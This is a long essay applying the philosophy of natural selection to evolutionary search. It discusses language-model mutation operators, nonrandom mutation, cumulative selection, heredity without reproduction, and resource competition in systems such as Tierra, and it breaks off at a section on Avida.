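Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that the dispute over Campbell's theory has lasted more than half a century partly because neither side defined "blindness" properly. He describes each idea by three quantities: how likely the person was to produce it, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the person already knew about its usefulness. A beginner's lucky guess and an expert's first attempt may be equally useful, but only the expert had reason to expect success. On this account, blindness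 is a matter of degree, and variation operators can also be more or less blind.

### From bit flips to language models

Operators differ in what information they receive about the candidates and the task. The table lists them roughly from least to most directed, although the order can change with the task.

| Operator | Information it receives | What the information affects |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flip | One parent | Nothing beyond the starting point |
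| Recombination | Two or more parents | Which existing parts a child can have |
| Self-adjusting mutation | A parent and evidence of which step sizes have worked | The size of the change |
| Estimation of distribution | All the candidates that survived a round | The probability of each feature or combination |
| Language model given code | A parent program and an instruction, read with general knowledge of code | The content of the change |
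| Language model given feedback | A parent, its score, a record of its attempts and its errors | The content of the change, in response to particular failures |

A bit flip is blind in the biologist's sense, and so were the mutations in Lawrence Fogel's experiments of the 1960s. Fogel changed one small machine at random and kept the new version if it predicted better. Cziko (1995), in *Without Miracles*, compares this procedure to improving a stew by changing the recipe at random, tasting both pots and discarding the worse one. A cook who finds the meat underdone knows to cook it longer. Fogel's method was like a complete novice's, because the faults of the current machine did not influence the next mutation.

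Even simple operators can contain some of the programmer's knowledge. There are a vast number of ways to change a program one character at a time, and most of them break it. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains that most genetic programming therefore treats code as a tree or graph and adds whole blocks, such as an if/else statement. The operator uses no information about the task, but it avoids many changes that would be useless in any task.

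Recombination uses no scores, yet it can produce improvements far more often than random changes do. Suppose two strings of 100 bits are scored by their number of ones, and each has 90 ones, with its zeros in different places from the other's. Flipping one random bit of either string improves it 10% of the time. A child that takes each bit at random from one parent or the other scores higher than both parents about 41% of the time. This is because earlier rounds of selection filled both parents with useful bits, not because the operator contains any knowledge of the task.

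Evolution strategies can adjust the size of their mutations. Ingo Rechenberg proposed a rule that makes mutations larger if more than one in five succeed, and smaller if fewer do. The search then takes large steps when improvements are easy to find and small ones near a good solution. In its simplest form, the rule does not set the direction of the steps. Vasylenko and Livnat make a similar point about biology. A mutation in a DNA-repair protein might raise the mutation rate across the genome, and selection might favour that, but each resulting mutation would still be accidental.

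Estimation-of-distribution algorithms replace mutation with a statistical model of the better candidates. They generate a sample of candidates, score them and keep the best. They then fit a probability distribution to the ones they kept and draw the next sample from it.

The simplest version treats each position separately. After one generation, the three best strings in the six-bit search are 111011, 110100 and 001011. Each position has a 1 in two of the three strings, except the fourth, which has a 1 in only one. The model therefore puts a 1 in the fourth position with probability 1/3 and in each of the others with probability 2/3. A string drawn from this distribution is all ones about once in 23 tries, compared with once in 64 for a string chosen uniformly at random.

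This version fails if the right value for one position depends on the value of another. If the only good solutions to a two-bit problem are 00 and 11, each position is a 1 in half of them, so a model that treats the positions separately produces a bad solution half the time. A multivariate model can learn that the two bits should match. Vasylenko and Livnat use a small neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, which strengthens the connections between units that tend to be active together. In each generation, they train it on the surviving strings and use it to generate the whole next generation. The network never receives the scoring function, so all its information about the task comes from which strings survived.

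### Language models that read the parent

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, introduced a language model as the mutation operator for programs. Their "diff model" was trained on programmers' code changes and the short messages they wrote to describe them. Given a program and a message, the model predicts a suitable edit.

Their main experiment evolved Python programs that build two-dimensional walking robots. The model received the parent program and one of three messages. In 40% of cases the message described a change to the function that builds the robot, in 30% a change to that function's parameters, and in 30% a small change to the function. The model did not receive the robot's score or a description of how it had fallen over. Its original training had not included this kind of robot task either, so its advantage over random mutation came from general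 knowledge of how people edit code.

The researchers measured that advantage in a smaller experiment, starting with a correct function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They introduced up to five bugs (four wrong variable names and a division by three instead of two), then tested whether a single mutation could repair the function. An ordinary genetic-programming operator became exponentially less likely to succeed as the number of bugs grew. With five bugs, it failed in all 100,000 trials, while the diff model could repair all five at once.

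The ordinary operator can make all five repairs at once only by coincidence. If each repair had an independent chance of one in 20, all five would happen together about once in three million tries. The language model makes related changes together, because a programmer who corrects one variable name usually corrects the others. The test suits the model, though, since misnamed variables are easy to recognise without knowing what the program is for.

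GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a system that evolves the prompts of AI systems, gives its variation operator much more information. The search picks a promising candidate, runs it on a small batch of tasks, and records the system's reasoning and tool use. A feedback function returns a score and text, such as a compiler's error message or a list of requirements the answer failed to meet. A language model receives all of this along with the current prompt, identifies which instructions contributed to the failures, and writes a new version. GEPA tests the new prompt on the same tasks and adds it to the pool only if the score improves.

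One evolved prompt controls the second search in a question-answering system that needs facts from several documents. The original prompt named the inputs and the output in a single sentence. The evolved prompt warns against rephrasing the original question and explains how to look for the missing information. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the system should search for the region. This advice addresses a particular mistake, and a random change of wording would almost never produce it. Turing imagined an experimenter who traced a machine's weakness to its cause and chose a mutation to correct it. GEPA uses a language model to do this.

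Across six tasks, GEPA scored 6% higher on average than GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes a model's weights, and needed up to 35 times fewer trial runs. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the feedback, because GEPA also differs from GRPO in what it changes and in keeping a varied pool of parents.

A language model's biases can also steer a search away from useful variation. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection. They asked a model to mutate a small program, accepted any valid result, and repeated this for 300 steps. To separate new structures from small substitutions, they reduced each program to a "skeleton", in which, for example, "turn left" and "turn right" count as the same action. The median run with a language model produced about ten different skeletons, compared with about 143 per run for an ordinary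 random operator. Some runs ended up alternating between two programs.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When Gurkan and colleagues asked for "exploratory modifications", the model produced an average of 140 skeletons per run, almost as many as the random operator, but when they asked for "a small mutation", it averaged 1.7. The number also varied between models. One with reasoning enabled produced 225 skeletons in a run, although they tested each combination of model and prompt only once in that comparison. They used a small artificial language and did not measure how well the programs worked, so the results may not apply to systems such as AlphaEvolve.

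Directed variation is compatible with the minimal conditions for evolution, but the experiment points to a risk for evolutionary search. An operator that keeps producing the same few designs can remove the variation that evolution needs.

### Nonrandom mutation in biology

Biologists disagree about how random mutation is. Some organisms have molecular mechanisms that raise the mutation rate under certain environmental conditions. Merlin (2010) reports in *Evolutionary Chance Mutation* that some researchers think some of these mechanisms challenge the consensus that mutations are random with respect to adaptation, but Merlin defends the consensus. Raising the rate can work like Rechenberg's rule, giving the organism more mutations without making the useful ones a larger share of the total.

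In his theory of interaction-based evolution, Adi Livnat goes further and rejects the idea that mutation must be either random or Lamarckian. Vasylenko and Livnat use "Lamarckism" to mean that an organism senses its immediate environment and responds with a beneficial change that its offspring inherit. Livnat proposes that the probability of a particular mutation depends on information built up in the genome over many generations. The mutation could then be more likely where it is useful, even though nothing in the organism detects the present need.

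Vasylenko and Livnat's main evidence concerns the sickle-cell mutation, which protects against malaria but causes disease in people who inherit two copies. Measurements of how often individual mutations arise showed that this one arises anew more often in sub-Saharan Africans, whose ancestors lived with malaria for many generations, than in northern Europeans. It also arises more often in the gene where it gives protection than in a closely related gene where it does not. A later study found a similar pattern for a mutation that protects against African sleeping sickness. Vasylenko and Livnat also describe evidence that genes which work together are more likely to fuse, possibly because the cell brings them close together in the nucleus, where errors in copying or repair could join them.

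Two mutations are little evidence for a new theory of evolution, and Livnat took part in both studies. Showing that a mutation arises more often in one population also does not establish why. But even if Livnat is right, people with one copy of the sickle-cell mutation would still survive malaria more often and pass the mutation to some of their children, and biologists would have no reason to stop calling this natural selection. Randomness is therefore better understood as a claim about how mutation usually works than as part of the definition of evolution.

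Livnat's distinction also separates the operators of evolutionary search. An estimation-of-distribution algorithm is nonrandom but not Lamarckian, because its model learns only from the survivors. GEPA is closer to Lamarckism, because its operator uses a description of a failure to write a remedy into the text that the next candidate inherits. Lamarckism is implausible in biology partly because an organism would have to work backwards from a useful trait to the genetic change that produces it. Working backwards is much easier with a prompt, because a language model can often identify which instruction caused a mistake.

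### An operator that always improves

The hardest case for Godfrey-Smith's view would be an operator that always makes a child score higher than its parent. In the six-bit search, it could turn one 0 into a 1 every time it made a child. If each of the original four strings, with scores of 2, 3, 3 and 1, were replaced by one child, the average score would rise without any selection, as in the earlier example where a language model adds a point to every child's score.

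Now suppose the search keeps the same operator but lets only the two best strings reproduce, with two children each. All four children score 4, so the average rises from 2.25 to 4. In the Price equation, the selection term is 0.75 and the transmission term is 1.0. Heritable differences in score now cause differences in reproduction, so this round counts as evolution under Godfrey-Smith's summary, even though every child scores higher than its parent. The best string would have reached six ones after three rounds in either case, so how much credit selection deserves is a separate question.

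A still more powerful operator would return 111111 whatever parent it received. The children would then resemble their own parents no more than they resembled any other string, and after one round all the strings would be identical. Evolution would stop because heredity and variation had disappeared. Directedness does not by itself remove these conditions, but an operator this powerful does.

A process that always delivers improvements may include a hidden selection step. GEPA tests each new prompt on a batch of tasks and discards it if it does not beat its parent. Someone who looked only at the pool of surviving prompts would think that the operator never failed. But the rejected prompts are also part of the population's history, and GEPA is selecting when it discards them before they can leave offspring.

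## Heredity and iteration: whether improvements accumulate along lineages

Discarding bad candidates only once achieves little. Natural selection could build something as complicated as an eye because each generation inherited the improvements of earlier ones. An evolutionary search needs an equivalent of this inheritance, and several well-known methods provide it in ways that have no close counterpart in biology.

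### Five changes, all at once or one at a time

If a program needs five changes before it works well, and a variation operator makes each one independently with probability 1 in 100, a single attempt contains all five with probability (1/100)⁵. A search that always starts from the original program therefore needs about 10 billion attempts. If the search instead keeps each change as soon as it appears and starts the next attempt from the improved program, each change takes about 100 attempts, and all five take about 500.

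Arthur (2026) gives the general result in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. If each of L changes has probability p, independent attempts take 1/p^L tries on average, while step-by-step selection takes at most about L/p. The figure of 500 is for the worst case, in which the changes must come in a fixed order. If they can come in any order, the search can look for all the missing ones at once, and the average falls to a little over 200.

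This calculation assumes that each change raises the score by itself. If two of the five help only when both are present, a search that keeps only improvements has to find both in a single attempt. That takes about 10,000 tries, so the total rises from 500 to about 10,300. If the score rises only when all five are present, there are no partial improvements to keep, and the search again takes 10 billion tries.

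Arthur illustrates the problem with Lewis Carroll's word puzzle of turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. Four changes are enough if any string of letters is allowed, but if every step must be an English word, one route takes five (HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL), and some pairs of words may have no route. Programming is often like the stricter puzzle, because a half-finished change can stop a program from running.

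The search must also keep the improvements it finds. If later edits undo them too often, the search becomes effectively random. Arthur calls the rate of loss at which this happens the "error threshold". Many evolutionary searches store their best candidates unchanged, so a bad edit wastes one attempt without erasing earlier improvements.

Filtering the same candidates repeatedly does not accumulate improvements. Arthur borrows an example from the philosopher Karen Neander of beads poured through a cylinder fitted with finer and finer meshes. Only the smallest beads reach the bottom, but the finest mesh alone would have produced the same result. AlphaEvolve's evaluator works like this when it gives a new program easy tests before hard ones. The early tests save computing time but do not create better programs.

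### The weasel program

Richard Dawkins illustrated cumulative selection with a small computer program in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The program starts with a random string of letters, and its target is a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". In each generation it copies the current string many times with occasional random errors, picks the copy most similar to the target, and makes the next copies from that one.

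Arthur uses a simpler version, a combination lock with 23 letter wheels, one for each letter of the phrase. Opening the lock by trying one random combination per second would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays in place once it shows the correct letter, it takes about ten minutes.

The usual objection, which Dawkins raised himself, is that the program contains the answer from the start, whereas evolution has no target. Arthur replies that the example is about how long random changes would take to reach a complex result if selection kept partial successes. For that purpose, it doesn't matter that the programmer knows the result.

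The objection is weaker against evolutionary search as engineers use it, because an evaluator can check that a method multiplies matrices correctly, and count its multiplications, without containing the best method. A more serious weakness of Dawkins's weasel program is that it gives credit for every correct letter, even though a half-correct phrase means nothing. In real tasks, a step toward the solution may earn no credit by itself.

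### Best-of-n sampling and hill climbing

Best-of-n sampling, which has the same structure as the culling case, gets none of this benefit. In the five-change example, 500 independent attempts have about a one in 20 million chance of including a complete solution. Adding more attempts helps little. Arthur calculates that a billion random tries should be enough to find a particular string of about six letters. A billion searchers with a billion tries each would extend that only to twelve letters.

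The gap is much smaller if the variation operator is good. Suppose a language model makes each of the five changes correctly half the time. Getting all five at once then takes 32 independent attempts on average, while step-by-step selection takes at most about ten. An engineer might reasonably prefer the independent attempts, because they can all run at the same time.

Best-of-n sampling becomes cumulative when the winner is the starting point for another batch. Each generation of Dawkins's program is a best-of-n round whose winner starts the next.

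Hill climbing is the smallest version of the loop. The search makes one changed copy of its current candidate and keeps whichever of the two scores higher. Lawrence Fogel's early experiments with small machines worked this way, and so does the five-change search. Hill climbing clearly accumulates improvements, but it's harder to say whether it is evolution. Differences in score determine which candidates have offspring, but heredity is defined by comparison with other members of the population, and here there are none.

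Arthur separates cumulative selection from evolution. For cumulative selection, he requires that an entity's features vary randomly, that some of its states last longer than others, and that variation stays below the error threshold. He does not require a population or reproduction. In a lottery example, it makes no difference whether the player copies the correct numbers onto a new ticket or erases the wrong ones on the old ticket. Likewise, a hill climber gives the same result whether it edits a copy of a file or edits the original and undoes the changes that fail. Arthur accepts that biologists may want to keep the word "evolution" for populations that reproduce.

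His distinction fits hill climbing well. Hill climbing is clearly cumulative selection but only marginally evolution, because it has one lineage and the only competition is between a parent and its child. The lack of a population is also a practical problem, because if the candidate reaches a design that no single change can improve, the search has no other lineage to continue from and no second parent to recombine it with.

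### When every candidate shapes the next parent

Some evolution strategies have many candidates in each round but only one parent. The search makes copies of a neural network, adds small random changes to the weights of each copy, and scores them all. It then combines the changes into a single new network and discards the copies. In a common version, the rule is

new weights = old weights + step size × average of [(score − average score) × change]

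Here is one round for a network with two weights, both of which start at zero.

| Copy | Change to the two weights | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (+1, 0) | 3 | +1 |
| B | (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| C | (0, +1) | 2 | 0 |
| D | (0, −1) | 2 | 0 |

With a step size of 1, the new weights are (0.5, 0), which match none of the four copies. B had the lowest score, but it influenced the result as much as A did. B's change made the network worse, so the rule moves the weights in the opposite direction.

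In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues used a method of this kind to fine-tune language models, that is, to adjust trained models for particular tasks. They changed all of the models' billions of weights, using only 30 copies of the model in each round. Many researchers had doubted that the method could work on models that large.

Despite its name, this method fits the minimal conditions for evolution poorly. Every copy in the next round starts from the same new network, so A has no offspring that resemble A more than they resemble B. A copy with low fitness also pushes the next generation towards its opposite, whereas in nature, an organism that reproduces badly simply leaves few descendants. Some evolution strategies average only the best copies, which is closer to sexual reproduction with many parents. The version in the table is easier to describe as one network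 that changes repeatedly, guided by an estimate of the slope.

Some philosophers would count a search without individual parents as evolution. In *Populations without Reproduction*, Charbonneau (2014) divides reproduction into the production of new members and the inheritance of traits, and argues that a population can have the effects of both without any lineages. In his thought experiment, a researcher makes artificial bacteria that cannot reproduce, exposes them to a poison, counts the survivors of each type, and makes a new batch in the same proportions. After enough rounds, the most resistant type dominates, although no bacterium had a parent. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms work in much the same way, because they also build each generation from a summary of the survivors.

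*Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2020) develops this into a replacement for Lewontin's conditions. Minimal evolution requires variation that affects fitness and "memory", a correlation between a population's make-up at one time and its make-up later. To produce adaptations, the population must also regenerate: some process must keep replacing its members. Otherwise it will probably die out before useful changes can accumulate.

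Papale's biological example is Joan Roughgarden's model of animals and the microbes that live in them. Successful combinations contribute more hosts to one shared pool and more microbes to another, and the next generation is formed by pairing hosts and microbes from these pools at random. Beneficial microbes become more common in the hosts, even though no pairing is the offspring of an earlier one. By this standard, the averaging method could also be full evolution, because its memory is in the single set of weights and it generates a new population every round.

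Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, argue that evolution needs lineages to produce complex adaptations, at least in biology. They say that in Charbonneau's example of bacteria, the researcher does all the important work. They compare the bacteria to a person who seems to swim well because helpers underwater control every movement. Pigeon breeders also interfere, but their pigeons still reproduce.

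They also criticise Papale's definition of memory. Suppose half a population is black and half is white, and black individuals have three offspring each while white ones have one. The next generation is three quarters black. This is plainly natural selection, but the two generations differ so much that Papale's definition gives the population a weak memory. It seems a small change could fix this. If Papale compared the new generation with its parents after counting each parent once for every offspring, the two would match exactly.

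The objection about what does the copying is harder to answer, and it could apply to almost all evolutionary search. AlphaEvolve's programs, for example, don't copy themselves either.

### Who does the reproducing

In Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, reproduction has three parts: a new individual appears, particular earlier individuals are the main cause of it, and the new individual is of the same kind as they are. He takes a permissive view of hard cases, such as what he calls formal reproduction, in which a parent passes on its structure without passing on any material. Prions, which are misfolded proteins, do this by making normal proteins take the same shape.

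Zhang and Li accept that prions form lineages in this way, which suggests that their objection to the artificial bacteria combines two complaints. The first is that no bacterium has a particular parent, because the researcher works from a count of types. The second is that someone else copies the bacteria. Only the second applies to AlphaEvolve, where each child is an edited version of a particular program.

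*Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*, a LessWrong post, summarises Godfrey-Smith's three types of reproducer. Simple reproducers, such as bacteria, use their own machinery. Collective reproducers, such as animals, consist of parts that can themselves reproduce. Scaffolded reproducers, such as genes and viruses, rely on outside machinery. A virus evolves even though the cell it infects makes the copies. A candidate program is similar, since the computer copies the file and the variation operator edits it.

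A lineage can continue even when something outside it does the copying. *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?* argues that a genome biologists build in the laboratory belongs to the lineage of the genome they modelled it on. By the same reasoning, a child program would belong to its parent's lineage, whatever software produced it.

Scaffolding limits what selection can change. A virus may evolve a better way to exploit its host's machinery. In an ordinary evolutionary search, by contrast, selection can make candidates better at their task, but it cannot improve the accuracy of the copying or the way the language model writes edits, because both belong to the search loop rather than to the candidates. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a partial exception, because its candidates are agents that rewrite their own code.

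The biologist Paul Rainey applies a similar idea to people and AI. In a 2025 article, he and Michael Hochberg considered whether humans and AI could together become a new kind of evolutionary individual, citing as precedent the complex cell, which formed when one ancient microbe came to live inside another. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes one possible route, in which social institutions give every child an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. The rule for passing on the AI matters more than the device itself, because the rule would give each person-AI pair its own parent pairs, and selection could then act on the pairs as units.

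Rainey contrasts this with today's large language models, which companies retrain and update. These models have "persistence without descent" because they retain improvements without reproducing. In the framework he shares with Hochberg, such systems could still act as scaffolds that change the conditions under which humans evolve. Rainey calls his analysis speculative, and it concerns a population of people with AI systems rather than candidates in a search. But like scaffolded reproduction, it relies on the principle that heredity can depend on arrangements outside the parent.

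### Inheriting what a parent learned

Candidates can also inherit what their parents learned. Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, trains several neural networks in parallel by gradient descent, each with different settings, such as the step size. Periodically, the program replaces the weights and settings of a weak network with those of a strong one and makes small random changes to the copied settings. The new network then continues training from the point the strong one had reached. The 150 agents described earlier, by contrast, did not pass on their training.

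Inheriting acquired improvements is Lamarckian but compatible with natural selection. Darwin believed that organisms could inherit acquired traits, and Lewontin's conditions do not restrict when parents acquire the traits they pass on.

When copies inherit trained weights, the source of an improvement is harder to identify. Suppose four networks have accuracies of 70%, 72%, 75% and 80%. Replacing the weakest with a copy of the strongest raises the average from 74.25% to 76.75%. If each network then gains three points from further training, the average reaches 79.75%. Selection contributed 2.5 points and training contributed three. The training gains would have accumulated even in a single network, whereas the theory of natural selection has to explain how organisms become better adapted even though they usually do not inherit most of what their parents learned.

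The weights and settings also spread together, so if a network is ahead because it started with lucky weights, its settings will be copied even if they are mediocre. A setting that improves performance only after long training may disappear before that happens.

### Copying between lineages

When a strong network replaces a weak one in population-based training, we can say either that the weak network died and the strong one had a child, or that the weak network survived and copied the strong one's weights. The choice of description makes no practical difference as long as the program copies everything, because the result clearly descends from the strong network. Descent is harder to trace when a candidate takes only some of its parts from elsewhere.

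In the clearest biological cases of natural selection, individuals inherit only from their parents (vertical transmission), so lineages branch like a tree. In horizontal transmission, traits pass between members of the same generation, as when companies borrow ideas from their competitors. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that natural selection "loses traction" as AI developers share improvements across lineages, and they consider this sharing a reason to doubt that AI development is a paradigm case of natural selection.

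Their argument is about the development of AI in general, but sharing also happens within a search. AlphaEvolve's language model receives the parent program along with several other programs as "inspirations", so a child can include ideas from them too.

The effect depends on where the borrowed parts come from. Suppose a population scores 10 on average, the candidates chosen as parents average 14, and each part of a candidate adds to its score independently.

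| Where a child gets its parts | Expected score |
|---|---|
| All from its own parent | 14 |
| Three quarters from its own parent, one quarter from the whole population at random | 13 |
| All from the whole population at random | 10 |
| All from the chosen parents at random | 14 |

The children in the last two rows have no particular parent, so candidates no longer form separate lineages. Yet the improvement disappears in one case and survives completely in the other. Borrowing weakens selection when it brings back parts of rejected candidates. If a search borrows only from its best candidates, it can keep its gains even without separate lineages.

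Individual parts can also have their own lineages. Boudry and Friederich mention that genes often pass horizontally between bacteria, and biologists have no doubt that bacteria evolve by natural selection. A useful gene can spread by descent in one place and by transfer in another.

The table assumes that parts work independently, which is often false. Zhang and Li argue that a complex adaptation involving both an animal and its microbes needs suitable mutations in each, and these are hard to keep together if the partners separate every generation. Computer programs have the same difficulty. For example, a search function that works only on a sorted list will fail in a program that no longer sorts its data. Vertical inheritance keeps such parts together while selection improves them. A language model can sometimes repair the mismatch by rewriting the borrowed code, but a simple recombination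 operator cannot. Island populations are a compromise, because each island can develop its own combination of parts and only occasionally receives a candidate from another.

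## Competition for resources, in nature and inside a computer

Darwin's theory of natural selection grew out of the economist Thomas Malthus's argument that human populations tend to outgrow their food supply. Darwin read Malthus's essay in October 1838, fifteen months into his research. He later wrote, in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, that the idea for his theory struck him at once. Every species produces more young than can survive, so the young compete, and those with small advantages are more likely to live to breed.

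The minimal conditions for evolution do not include a shortage of resources. A population could have variation, heredity and differences in fitness while every member had plenty of food and space. If shortage is a further condition, the candidates in an evolutionary search must have something to compete for, and a search that never discards a candidate might not qualify as evolution.

### Selection with nothing in short supply

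Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, accepts that Darwin started from Malthus but denies that competition for a scarce resource is essential to the argument. In his example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster becomes a larger part of the population, although neither takes anything from the other. He also cites Darwin's remark that a plant at the edge of a desert struggles against the drought, which does not require a rival plant. Mallet, in *The struggle for existence*, notes that Darwin's phrase covered both natural selection and ecological competition, which most textbooks now treat separately.

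*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* gives a similar example. Every individual splits into two offspring of its own type. Type A individuals have a more efficient metabolism and split after one day, while type B individuals take two days. If the population starts with one of each, after ten days there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of type A and 2⁵ = 32 of type B, a ratio of 32 to 1, even though no resource has run short.

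Godfrey-Smith calculates each type's daily growth factor, λ, from a standard equation for populations in which individuals reproduce at different ages:

1 = Σ λ^(−x) l(x) m(x)

Here l(x) is the chance of surviving to age x, m(x) is the number of offspring at that age, and the sum runs over all ages. Type A has two offspring at age one, so 1 = 2/λ and λ = 2. Type B has two at age two, so 1 = 2/λ² and λ = √2, or about 1.41. The ratio of A to B therefore grows by a factor of √2 every day, which gives the ratio of 32 after ten days.

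He considers this a clear case of evolution by natural selection, even though every individual leaves exactly two offspring. This is why his summary refers to rates of reproduction. The same effect could occur in an evolutionary search where each program can become a parent as soon as its test ends. Faster programs could then leave more descendants per hour than slower programs with the same score.

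Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues that found large differences in growth of this kind among RNA molecules in a mixture of building blocks and a copying enzyme. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. Without the chemical, the mutant and ordinary RNA both doubled every minute. With it, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and ordinary RNA every 4.1 minutes. At those rates, if the two started in equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber ordinary RNA by about 35 to 1 after twenty minutes with the chemical, even if the building blocks were unlimited.

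Scarcity is therefore not a minimal condition, though Lewontin mentions that Williams included a limit on population size in a formal version of the theory to make it more complete.

### What competition adds

Suppose two dishes each start with 500 individuals of each type. One dish has unlimited room, while the other has room for only 1,000 individuals, so random deaths remove the surplus as they reproduce.

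| | Start | After ten days, unlimited room | After ten days, room for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 500 | 512,000 | about 970 |
| Type B | 500 | 16,000 | about 30 |
| A's share | 50% | 97% | 97% |

A's share grows equally fast in both dishes. With unlimited room, type B falls behind A but still multiplies 32-fold, while in the crowded dish it nearly disappears. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, α (competition) is high only in the crowded dish.

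The difference matters when selection has to produce something new. In *The Nature of Philosophy and the Philosophy of Nature*, a review of Godfrey-Smith's 2014 textbook, Lewens explains this with three genetic designs, X, Y and Z, each producing a better eye than the last. Z is more likely to arise by mutation from Y than from X, so if selection increases the number of organisms with Y, Z has more chances to appear. Selection can therefore help explain where a new adaptation comes from as well as why it spreads.

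This explanation requires Y to become more common in absolute numbers, not only as a share of the population. Godfrey-Smith suggests that scarce resources link a type's share to its absolute numbers. Lewens objects that if resources are extremely scarce, every type may decline, with the better type declining more slowly.

For example, suppose each organism has one offspring, which has design Z one time in 1,000 if the parent is a Y and one time in a million if the parent is an X. A population of 1,000 Y and 9,000 X then produces about one Z per generation. After a famine that leaves 500 Y and 50 X, Y's share has risen from 10% to 91%, but the population produces only about one Z every two generations. Lewens would still give selection some credit, because a Z would appear only about once in 20 generations if the famine had instead left 500 X and 50 Y. He therefore prefers to say that selection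 makes the population's search more efficient.

Lewens is right about shrinking populations. A type's share of the population stays proportional to its number only if the population size is constant, and scarcity does not guarantee that. Many evolutionary searches do have a constant size and produce a fixed number of children in each round. If Y's share of the parents doubles in such a search, Y gets twice as many chances to produce Z, so Godfrey-Smith's claim fits these searches better than it fits nature.

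Competition can also make selection more sensitive. Lewens says that Darwin valued intense struggle because it let very slight differences decide which organisms survived, and because it killed poorly adapted organisms before they could mate with better ones and dilute their advantages. The programmer of an evolutionary search controls this intensity directly by setting what share of the population become parents. If scores follow a bell curve, parents from the top half average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and parents from the top tenth average about 1.75. But choosing fewer parents removes variation that later rounds might need.

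### What is scarce in a search

In many searches, candidates compete most visibly for places in the population. In the six-bit example, strings A and D lost their places to E and F. AlphaEvolve's bins make this competition more local.

A programmer can remove this shortage by keeping every candidate in an archive, since storing a program takes almost no space, but testing each one still takes processor time. Suppose a search starts with one program, discards nothing, and gives every program one child per round. After 30 rounds it has more than a billion programs, and if each test takes one second, one machine needs about 34 years to test them all. When a single test can take 100 compute-hours, as in AlphaEvolve, the search runs out of computing time after far fewer programs. Malthus's argument therefore applies inside a computer too, with evaluations and processor time in place of food.

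A search with an archive therefore has to choose which candidates become parents, and how it chooses determines how strongly they compete. For example, suppose one search keeps a fixed population of ten programs and another has archived 1,000. All these programs score 1, and both searches draw one parent at a time with a probability proportional to its score. Each search then finds a program that scores 2. In the fixed population, the new program replaces one of the ten, and its chance of being the next parent is 2 in 11, or 18%. In the archive, it joins the other 1,000, and its chance is 2 in 1,002, or 0.2%. The archived programs still compete, because each draw selects only one parent, but a better program barely reduces the others' chances.

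If the archive search draws only from its ten best programs, the chance rises to 18% again. The other programs leave no offspring, as if they had died, but the programmer can let them reproduce again by changing the rule. This can help if the leading programs stop improving, which is partly why the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier agents.

An archive therefore doesn't by itself stop a search from being evolution. In the extreme case, an archive gives every candidate the same number of children at the same rate. This removes competition, but it also removes differences in reproduction, which are a minimal condition for evolution.

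### Tierra

In ordinary evolutionary search, the search program selects which candidates stay in the population and which become parents. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2021) contrasts this with systems in which programs copy themselves or reproduce for as long as they survive. Populations in such systems can grow, shrink or die out, and selection does not happen in synchronized rounds.

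The best-known early system of this kind is Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) describes a "soup", a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. He placed in it a single program of 80 instructions, designed only to copy itself. The program found its own beginning and end, reserved a block of memory of the same size, copied itself into that block one instruction at a time, and released the copy to run independently. The system introduced errors, including about one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

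In Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, programs compete for processor time, the "energy" resource, and memory, the "material" resource. The system gives each program a short turn on the processor. Once memory is about 80% full, a routine called the "reaper" starts to delete programs. It generally deletes older programs first, but those that make many errors are deleted sooner. The first program's descendants typically fill the memory with about 375 copies after 400,000 instructions, which took about two minutes on Ray's laptop.

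A program in Tierra cannot overwrite another's memory, but it can read and run the code there, which allowed parasites to evolve. A single flipped bit can turn the marker for a program's copying routine into the marker for the program's end. The program then measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lack the copying routine. These offspring can reproduce only by running the routine of a nearby program. They do not damage this host directly, but they compete with it for space and processor time.

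Programs of 79 instructions then evolved, and some of them resisted the parasites. Other programs became "hyper-parasites". When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and used it to copy the hyper-parasite. Ray had not written an evaluator that rewarded any of this. Competition between programs had created new ways to reproduce, which could not happen through the simple growth of types A and B. Ray hoped for an explosion of diversity like the one among animals in the Cambrian period, but he acknowledged that Tierra fell far short of that.

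Once memory is full, creatures must die before new ones can be born. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that without the reaper, the creatures would live forever and leave no room for new ones.

Schmidgall and Hays's own system reached a similar state. It had a row of 32 cells, each with room for one small neural network that had to balance a pole on a cart. A network died if the pole fell. At each step, a surviving network had some chance of placing a mutated copy in a neighbouring cell, but only if that cell was empty. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 steps on average. After about 300 networks had appeared, one could balance the pole indefinitely, and its descendants soon filled the row. With no deaths, no cells became empty, so reproduction and evolution stopped.

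### Complex functions in Avida

In Avida, a later system, programs also copy themselves, but they can get extra processor time by solving problems. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a complicated ability could evolve.

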